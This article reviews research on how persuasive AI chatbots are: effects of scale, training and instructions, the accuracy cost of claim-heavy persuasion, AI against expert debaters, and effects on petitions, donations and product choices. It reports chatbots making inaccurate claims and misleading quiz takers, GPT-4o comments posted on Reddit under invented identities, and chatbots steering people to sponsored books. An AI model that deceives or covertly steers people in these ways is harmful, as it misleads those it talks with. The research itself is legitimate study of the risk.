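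To measure the effect of scale, the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same conversational training. Among these models, a tenfold increase in pretraining computation was associated with an extra 1.8 points of persuasion. Across all the models, including commercial ones, the increase was 1.6 points. Commercial models alone showed no reliable link, because their developers train them differently after pretraining. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, yet they differed in persuasion by more than the 3.2 points predicted for a hundredfold increase in computation.

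The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to teach a version of GPT-4o to predict how far each possible reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This method raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without the help of a large AI company. Training models to imitate about 9,000 persuasive conversations added only 0.3 points, which could be chance.

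Finally, the researchers varied the instructions. They told some chatbots only to be as persuasive as possible. They told others to use a technique from research on persuasion, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or "deep canvassing" (drawing out the person's own views before making an argument). Telling chatbots to present plenty of facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Deep canvassing and moral appeals did worse than the basic instruction.

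Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated how far a chatbot could move opinions if someone combined the best model, training, instructions and personal information. They used part of the data to predict which conditions would be most persuasive and measured the effect in conversations they hadn't used for the prediction. The average effect was 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed with the chatbot's position.

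### Why information works

The December studies support a simple account of persuasion, in which people learn something relevant that they didn't know and adjust their opinion. Some theories of political psychology predict instead that facts will do little to change minds, because people reject evidence that conflicts with their loyalties. Those theories imply that a persuader should appeal to identity and values.

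The main evidence in *Levers* concerns claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. The instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, and each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval, 0.23 to 0.38). When told to use information, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

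The most persuasive combination made 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6 across all conditions. At 0.30 points per claim, the 16.9 extra claims would add roughly 5.1 points. The actual difference was 6.5 points (15.9 compared with 9.4), so the extra claims could explain most of it if each claim still adds as much at such high numbers.

The evidence that the claims themselves persuaded people is weaker. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but an instruction to use facts also changes a chatbot's tone, the length of its messages and what it leaves out. They compared only eight instructions, and the estimated correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

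Two other experiments restricted information more directly. When Lin and colleagues stopped their chatbots from using facts, the chatbots became far less persuasive. In the contest with expert debaters described in the next section, Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to messages of about 50 words instead of almost 300, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. Neither experiment fully isolates the effect of information, because a ban on facts may also make a model argue badly in other ways, and a short message also leaves less room for sympathy and stories.

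### The cost in accuracy

A chatbot can make many claims without many of them being true. *Levers* used an AI model with access to web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, the model's ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of two professional fact-checkers. Claims counted as accurate if they scored above 50, a lenient threshold, and 81% did.

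Most of the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. The table shows the share of claims rated accurate.

| Model | Other instructions | Told to use facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

The newer GPT-4o was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one. Choosing the most persuasive reply lowered accuracy in open models by 2.2 points. In the most persuasive combination, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across conditions. Because that combination also produced four times as many claims, a person would have seen about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

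David Rand, a senior author of both December studies, suggests that a chatbot told to keep producing facts eventually runs out of accurate ones and starts making inaccurate claims. If so, the errors are a side effect of making many claims and don't themselves make the chatbot more persuasive. *Levers* offers some support for this, since conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The researchers also told one model to make things up, which did not make it more persuasive. But this instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test can't show how persuasive a thoroughly dishonest chatbot would be.

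In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, although all of them were told to stick to facts. Politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the pattern, so it doesn't depend only on an AI fact-checker. Waldron reports that Gordon Pennycook, another senior author, compares it to social media, where users on the right share more inaccurate information than users on the left. Models learn from text like this and may repeat its errors when they argue for the same side.

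### Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok compared

The newest models in *Levers* dated from early 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven later models on 19,145 Americans. The topics were whether to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour and whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. It reports the change in the share of people on the chatbot's side, so its figures are not comparable with those in *Levers*.

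In August 2025, researchers compared four chatbots with real campaign videos. On tuition fees, the chatbots shifted an average of 20.3% of people to their side, and a video shifted 13.5%. On the minimum wage, the chatbots shifted 13.6%. The video for this issue failed to load, so the researchers used a result from an earlier study, which was 5.9% after adjusting for differences between the two samples. These comparisons are per person reached, and a campaign can show a video to people who would never agree to a political chat. A video also lasts only 30 to 60 seconds, whereas the chatbots wrote a median of 614 words over seven turns.

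A second experiment, in November 2025, assigned chatbots to argue against each participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. The margin of error on Claude's average is about 10 points either way, because its effect varied widely between issues and positions. The ranking is clearer within a single issue. On the minimum wage, Claude's effect was 16.7 points and Grok's was 10.7, each with a margin of error of just under 3 points. All of these models are now at least a year old, and developers can change a model's persuasiveness with an update, as the two versions of GPT-4o show.

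Chen and colleagues also compared the information instruction from *Levers* with a plain request to persuade. In the August experiment, they used the instruction word for word. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

| Model | Plain request | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (August) | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (August) | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
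| GPT-4.1 (August) | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (November) | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 (November) | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5 (November) | 20.4 | 11.0 |

Across all the models, the instruction made no clear difference. The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with their margins of error. The loss for OpenAI's models is better established, because it appeared with both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Claude ranked first when results for the two instructions were averaged, but GPT-5 did better than Claude when the researchers simply asked the models to persuade.

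To look for an explanation, the researchers had an AI model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. The use of sources and numbers had almost no relationship with opinion change. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person phone a state representative, had the strongest positive relationship, and GPT-5 used them most when given the plain request. Arguing against what the person said had the strongest negative relationship. But the person's response may have influenced the chatbot's strategy, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who has started to agree and more likely to argue with someone who hasn't.

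This result weakens "use facts" as general advice for persuasion, but it doesn't overturn the findings on information. *Levers* covered 707 positions and far more people, while Chen and colleagues covered two issues on which many Americans may already have heard the main facts. A later British study, *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), again found an advantage for information. The information instruction raised support for petitions by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other instructions. Conditions in which people said they had learned more also produced larger changes in attitude (correlation 0.87).

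All the chatbots in the November experiment were more persuasive when they argued for the liberal position. Claude's effect was 26.2 points when it argued for a policy and 11.8 when it argued against one. The left-leaning slant found in many models might help them make liberal arguments. But only people who opposed a policy heard the case for it, and they may have been easier to persuade than its supporters. Chen and colleagues also mention the choice of issues and the kind of people who join online studies as possible explanations. The models rarely refused to argue for either side. In the November experiment, the researchers found only one conversation in which a model, Claude, declined to persuade and discussed both sides instead.

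### Correcting false beliefs and spreading them

The same ability can be useful when someone believes something false. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

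Later experiments suggest that people did not believe the chatbot mainly because they think of computers as impartial experts. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations still reduced these beliefs when people thought they were talking to a human expert. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots reduced false beliefs about health despite people's knowledge that they were talking to an AI, not because of it.

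These averages combine very different reactions. *Just the Facts* (2026) repeated the conspiracy conversation, removing its features one at a time to see which were necessary. In the standard version, the standard deviation of people's belief ratings rose from 15.6 points before the conversation to 24.6 afterwards. The spread would not have changed if everyone's belief had fallen by the same amount, so some people must have moved much further than others.

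Part of the average fall may not have been caused by the conversation. The researchers admitted only people who rated their belief in the upper half of the scale. Some of them will have given an unusually high answer that day, and their next answer would tend to be lower even without a conversation. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 903 people, which included a group that talked with the AI about something unrelated.

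AI can also move people towards false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues' study of expert persuaders cites work in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. The evidence on claim density suggests a reason. If people respond to the number of relevant claims and can't check them during the conversation, a false claim may persuade them as well as a true one. The philosopher Adina Roskies likewise told Scientific American that "people are swayed by apparent facts, regardless of their accuracy."

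The truth may still have some advantage. A chatbot arguing against a conspiracy theory can usually find plenty of accurate evidence, while one arguing for it will soon have to invent evidence or choose facts selectively. Making chatbots more accurate would therefore limit arguments for the theory more than arguments against it. But a chatbot can still mislead people using only true statements if it leaves out other relevant facts, as in Chandra and colleagues' model of a sycophantic chatbot.

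### Does it help to know the person?

Many people worry that AI will use personal data to find the argument most likely to persuade each individual, and early results gave some reason for concern. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* found that people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology. A participant one standard deviation more liberal than another would give about $2 more, out of $100, to politicians who used liberal instead of conservative messages. But ratings of how persuasive a message seems don't show whether it changed the reader's mind.

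*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a debate experiment in which GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human opponent when it knew nothing about the other person, and significantly more persuasive than humans when it had minimal personal information. However, in the two studies in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

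*Levers* gives the most precise estimate, because it had many more participants. The researchers tried three methods:

- adding the person's initial opinion, and their written reasons for it, to the model's instructions;
- training the model on conversations that came with such details and with facts such as the person's age, education and party;
- using the same details to predict which reply would persuade that person most.

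On average, tailoring added 0.43 points (95% interval, 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and no tailoring method added more than 1 point. A campaign would gain about five times as much as this average by telling its chatbot to use more facts.

Tailoring can help only if different people respond to different arguments. Suppose one argument for a new railway moves commuters by 9 points and everyone else by 8, while another moves commuters by 8 and everyone else by 9. If the two groups are equally large, using either argument on everyone moves opinion by an average of 8.5 points, and giving each group its better argument raises this to 9. The small gain from tailoring in *Levers* therefore suggests that people mostly find the same arguments convincing.

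A chatbot without a personal profile may also learn much of what it needs during the conversation. Someone who says "I can't afford higher taxes" has told it which objection to answer. This could be one reason why conversations persuade more than fixed messages, and why a profile adds so little to them. *Levers* gave its models much less information than a personal assistant could learn from months of private conversations, so it doesn't show whether such an assistant could persuade more.

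### Are people only saying what researchers want to hear?

Participants who rate the same opinion before and after a chatbot argues for one side can easily guess what the researchers are looking for. Some might shift their rating to help the researchers, or to be polite to the chatbot, without changing their mind.

Politeness could explain part of the average effect, but it doesn't easily explain the differences between conditions. All the chatbots in *Levers* were obviously trying to persuade, and participants could not compare the instructions or versions behind them. Yet the newer GPT-4o moved people further than the older one, and the information instruction moved them further than the basic one. Similarly, American voters knew that the chatbot would try to change their minds, but they moved much less than Canadians and Poles did. Over a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later,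 which is also evidence against politeness alone, although some people may have remembered their earlier answers and tried to be consistent.

People's actions can provide another check on whether their attitudes sincerely changed. In the petition study, people who had talked to a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely in one experiment, and 19.7 in another, to sign a real petition with their name and email address. Signing takes more commitment than moving a slider, so the AI's influence was more than superficial. But the conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so the petitions can't confirm that the changes in attitude were sincere. Some people may also have signed to please the researchers. A more direct test would be to tell some participants that the researchers expect opinions to move and others that the researchers expect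 no change. If the two groups gave the same answers, politeness could not explain much of the effect.

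## Are AI systems more persuasive than people?

In text conversations, recent AI systems changed people's opinions more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Hackenburg and colleagues report this result in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, based on experiments they ran between October 2025 and May 2026. The AI's lead depended on writing faster and at greater length than a person can, and it disappeared when the researchers took that advantage away.

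### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

Three of the experiments measured attitudes to ten positions on British policy, using the 0–100 ratings and neutral control conversation described earlier. Participants were not told whether the persuader was an AI or a person. Participant and persuader took turns writing, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All received the instruction that had worked best in *Levers*, which was to give facts and evidence.

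The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points on average. The table shows how four groups of people compared with them.

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 3 weeks' notice, about 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
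| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The selected laypeople were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people who had competed in a four-round persuasion tournament. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the ten positions, picking those they expected to argue most persuasively. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, though probably few of those conversations were typed.

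The random laypeople could win only £10, which went to the best tenth of them. In each of the other groups, the four best persuaders won between £250 and £1,000. The selected laypeople and debaters also earned a bonus averaging a little over £8 per conversation, based on how they did relative to the AI.

A few people could have been as persuasive as the AI even if their group was less persuasive on average, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in those experiments. Most people held between 8 and 25 conversations, too few to distinguish talent from luck, so the researchers adjusted each estimate towards the average of that person's group, which makes outstanding individuals harder to find. Without the adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's at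 the 5% level. If everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, about 16 would have been expected by chance.

The AI led on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the position. It was 8.7 points at the lower quartile of initial agreement and 3.7 at the upper quartile. Part of this difference may be because someone who starts near 100 has little room to move, whoever is persuading them.

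### Coaching the debaters

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned to learn from the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with it, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view. They could also pick any point in those conversations and see what the AI would have written there. After two four-hour sessions, they tried again to persuade people on the same issues.

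The debaters' messages became 19% longer and contained 54% more fact-checkable claims. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the improvement could be chance. The AI still led by 4.1 points. This lead should be compared with the AI's 6.0-point lead over the debaters in the first experiment alone, because the 4.6 points in the table are based on the AI's average over three experiments.

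Eight hours is a short time to learn a new way of arguing. Debaters who practised against an AI for years might gain more than these debaters did, just as people have improved at board games by studying programs that beat them.

### Slowing the AI down

The other attempt to close the gap restricted the AI. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The researchers therefore made some AI persuaders wait as long as a debater would and write messages of similar length.

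Delaying a message is easy, but the models did not keep reliably to a requested length. The researchers dealt with this by changing the request each day to

$$\ell = \frac{E - pM}{1 - p}$$

where $E$ is the average length they wanted, $p$ is the share of the data they had already collected, and $M$ is the average length of the messages so far. If they wanted 51 words and the first half of the messages had averaged 60, they would ask for (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5, or 42 words, in the second half. The messages ended up averaging 55 words, with a delay of 92 seconds.

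Slowed to a human pace, the AI models were about as persuasive as coached debaters who were among the world's best. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The unrestricted AI did 4.2 points better than the slowed one. Because the researchers restricted speed and length together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

### What the extra words contained

Participants' ratings suggest that the restrictions mainly reduced how much information the AI gave them. On 100-point scales, participants rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower than the unrestricted one for both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned. They rated it only 6 or 7 points lower for how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was, and they found it more human-like.

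The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, a line fitted to the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the size of the effect (R-squared = 0.89). On that line, each doubling of the number of claims went with the same gain in persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared human persuaders with the unrestricted AI and adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference was 0.9 points and could have been zero.

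The number of claims can't explain everything, however. The coached debaters' 54% increase amounted to only 1.6 claims, so they must have made about five per conversation. The slowed AI made 12 and only tied with them. Going from 12 claims to 37 gained the AI about 4 points, so if claims worked the same way for everyone, going from five to 12 should have put the slowed AI more than 3 points ahead of the debaters. The debaters apparently persuaded people more with each claim, perhaps by choosing better ones or by responding more closely to what the other person had written.

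In 71% of their conversations, human persuaders reported using stories, the other person's values or open questions more than facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points.

### Why earlier contests were closer

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference in persuasiveness between AI and people was 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero, but the results varied far more than chance would explain. Seven of the 12 comparisons used single written messages by GPT-4 or older models instead of conversations, so the average is weak evidence of how persuasive a current chatbot is when it can reply.

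The debate experiment mentioned earlier, one of the seven studies, also shows how the rules of a contest can affect its result. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. When GPT-4 had no personal information about the people it debated, their odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 22% higher with GPT-4 than with a human, but the interval ran from 16% lower to 77% higher. When GPT-4 had details such as the person's age, education and party, the odds were 81% higher. With those details, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in 64% of the cases where the two differed.

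The published paper reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal information than without it. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate still favours personal information but is compatible with no benefit. This is consistent with the small gains from tailoring reported in *Levers*.

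Salvi and colleagues also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and its human opponents wrote more. Without longer messages or personal information about its opponents, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than people. The slowed AI's tie with the debaters is consistent with this result, although GPT-4 was also an older model and its opponents were not experts.

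Formal debates between AI and experienced debaters have been close too. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, in 100 written debates against 20 people. Independent raters, who did not know which side was the AI, judged it the winner 51.2% of the time. It had the sixth-highest average score among the 21 debaters. The model generally scored higher than people for clarity and confidence, but no higher for evidence or convincingness. An expert opponent in this kind of debate can answer each weak claim before the raters decide, while in a private chat only the person the AI is trying to persuade can do that.

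### Do people notice when the persuader is wrong?

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz to compare honest and misleading persuasion. People answered ten two-choice questions while chatting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuader had argued for.

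| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the persuader's answer when it was right | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Chose the persuader's answer when it was wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 62% when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55% when Claude did. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with about 14 for the human persuaders, so length may also have helped it here. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 was not clearly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders from the first experiment, though it was better at misleading people.

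Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 points and falling by roughly one point with each question. The fall came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. People who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice less often afterwards. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that people learned to discount the AI once they had seen it was unreliable.

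A persuader's errors are harder to catch in conversations about policy. A quiz taker who knows the answer can spot an error, but few people can check a figure about immigration or public spending from memory. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot.

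False claims seem to have persuaded people about as well as true ones. Counting only accurate claims made the prediction worse, lowering the R-squared from 0.89 to 0.75. This is only a correlation across groups of persuaders, because nobody randomly assigned people to hear either false claims or the same number of true ones. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so people's exposure to false claims depends heavily on which model a persuader uses.

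### What remained months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, and 2,782 people from the attitude experiments re-rated the same positions. About ten months had passed since the conversation for most of them, and about five months for the rest.

| | Straight after | 5 to 10 months later | 95% interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
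| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

The AI kept about a seventh of its effect, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Both effects may still have faded at the same rate, because a seventh of the human persuaders' original 7.3 points is about 1 point, which is well within the interval for their remaining effect. The AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points is clearer, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4.

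The follow-up showed no sign that the AI's effect faded sooner, though there was some reason to expect it to. Long messages that arrive instantly may leave people less opportunity to question them, and opinions that people form without much scrutiny tend not to last. The follow-up is also further evidence that participants weren't only being polite.

A shift of 2 points is small compared with the original 13. The AI would matter more if repeated conversations renewed or added to the effect, but most participants discussed each issue only once, so the follow-up doesn't show whether this happens.

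### Which comparison is fair?

The unrestricted result is the relevant one for a campaign choosing between a chatbot and a team of canvassers, because the campaign would have no reason to slow the chatbot down. The tie is more informative about whether AI systems argue better than people.

Even in the unrestricted contest, human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply, and Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could send AI-written text. Outside the experiment, a canvasser could keep a file of prepared answers and send 300 words in a few seconds. This would remove much of the AI's advantage in speed, although prepared text might not fit the conversation as well.

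Speech would narrow the gap too. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, including time spent reading and thinking. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute would say almost 240 words in the 95 seconds a debater needed for a message, and a talking AI could not speak much faster without becoming hard to follow. Meeting in person may also give people advantages such as rapport and status. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite large studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and in which attentive listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

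AI's persuasive advantage over people probably doesn't come from hiding that it is an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote every reply, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in persuading a machine. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that people were no harder to persuade when they knew the source. A chatbot run openly for a political party might still meet more resistance than one that discusses exercise.

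The experiments also paired strangers who had volunteered for online studies. Much persuasion happens between people who know each other, so the AI's lead over a stranger in a debate may not extend to a friend or a family doctor. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test experienced politicians, negotiators or salespeople.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) argues that lab contests cover only a small part of persuasion, which also includes building relationships over time, directing people's attention and shaping what a whole group believes. Overall, Linch places current AI systems between the average person and the average professional. This estimate relies heavily on how little effect AI persuasion appears to have had outside experiments, which is weak evidence about ability because even a capable AI system would have little effect if few people used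 it to persuade others.

Linch accepts that experiments may also underestimate AI, because ethical rules limit what researchers can let it do. Researchers in Zurich secretly posted comments by GPT-4o on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The comments changed minds more often than those of about 98% of the forum's users. In an OpenAI test that used the same kind of argument, paid raters had placed GPT-4o at only about the 78th percentile. The Reddit accounts had invented identities, including a trauma counsellor and a rape victim, which may have made their comments more convincing. But the two tests also measured success differently, so the false identities may explain only part of the gap.

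## Can AI persuade people to act?

After a few minutes of conversation with an AI system, people are more likely to sign a petition, they give more to charity, and they often choose the product the system promotes. These acts demand little, and researchers paid most participants to take part. There is less evidence on more demanding acts. The evidence is strongest for vaccination, while for voting it consists mainly of what people say they will do.

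### Real petitions

The petition experiments in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* involved 14,779 adults in the UK, some of whom took part twice. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, the voting system and pig welfare. Most participants talked to an AI model that tried to persuade them to sign without revealing this aim. About a fifth instead talked to an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average.

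Anyone willing to sign then had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and press a button. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished. As mentioned earlier, the persuasive conversations raised the signing rate, measured this way, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (September 2025) and 19.7 in the second (March 2026).

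The first experiment also measured acts that took money or effort, and the effects on these were modest. Participants received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could give some of it to the organisation. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI gave about 8p more than the control group. Participants could also raise 3p for the organisation with each click on the screen, up to 100 clicks, and the persuasive AI group made 2.3 more clicks. The difference in clicks was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition about child poverty.

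### Changing minds and prompting action

The chatbots' effects on attitudes were only weakly correlated with their effects on petition signing, which suggests that people did not act simply because their attitudes had changed. The first experiment tested 15 versions of the persuader, combining five models with three kinds of instruction. Across these versions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

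These correlations compare versions of the chatbot, not individuals, so they don't show that a person's attitude is unrelated to whether they sign. They are also imprecise. With only 15 versions, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% interval from about −0.47 to 0.55, and with eight strategies, 0.18 has an interval from about −0.60 to 0.79. The first experiment is evidence against a strong correlation between the two effects, but a moderate one is still possible.

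Of the individual instructions, telling a chatbot to give facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change attitudes, as in *Levers*, but it gave no advantage in collecting signatures.

| | Told to give facts about the issue | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the petition, first experiment | +0.20 standard deviations | +0.07 standard deviations |
| Signing, first experiment | +12 points | +13 points |
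| Signing, second experiment | +16 points | +20 points |

One explanation is that the two effects occurred mostly in different people. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. Someone who already wants ancient woodland protected doesn't need more facts about it, but may never have got round to signing anything. Political scientists draw a similar distinction between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether supporters' attitudes had simply been too close to the top of the scale to rise, but this did not explain the pattern.

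### Eight ways to ask

The second experiment compared eight strategies for getting people to act. The researchers took most of them from earlier research on behaviour.

| Strategy | What the chatbot did | Rise in signing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Chose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Helped the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Led the person from shared values to a specific pledge | 20.6 |
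| Emotional activation | Aroused empathy and outrage with vivid images | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Described the person as someone who acts on their values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Had the person imagine regretting that they did nothing | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Information on impact | Gave evidence of what one person's action achieves | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
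| Information on the issue | Gave facts and expert findings about the cause | 16.2 |

The strategies differed by more than chance would easily produce, but the differences were small compared with the overall effect. The best strategy raised signing by about one and a half times as much as the worst. The effects on attitudes varied far more, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that getting people into a conversation may be a bigger obstacle for a campaign than choosing the right technique.

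The eight strategies may also have had similar results because participants in all of them spent several minutes on the petition before being asked to sign it, while the control group talked about something else. A neutral discussion of the petition might therefore have produced some of the extra signatures, but the experiments did not include a group to test this.

### Giving to charity

In their final experiment comparing AI with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to give to that charity. Claude's strategy was to describe what individual donations achieve. After chatting for about ten minutes, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

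People who talked to Claude gave 21.3p more than a control group that had discussed a neutral subject, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more than the control group. The difference between Claude and the canvassers was 14.7p (interval 11.3p to 18.1p). The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with Claude, and those who gave donated about 13p more each.

In the petition experiment, participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven individual strategies, with the largest gap on helping participants plan what to do. But these ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, since Claude's instructions mentioned only one of the seven.

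About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the conversations with Claude nor those with canvassers had a detectable effect on the new donation, and the difference between the two was 1.4p (interval −2.2p to 5.0p). The lack of a detectable lasting effect matters less to a charity that already has the first donation than it would to a campaign that talks to voters months before an election. A £1 bonus is also easier to give away than money from someone's own budget, so the experiment provides little evidence about large or regular gifts.

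### Choosing a product

AI systems can also steer purchases. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", without telling most participants, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The five models behind the chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had similar effects.

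The detection score in the table is the share of books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

| How people found books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
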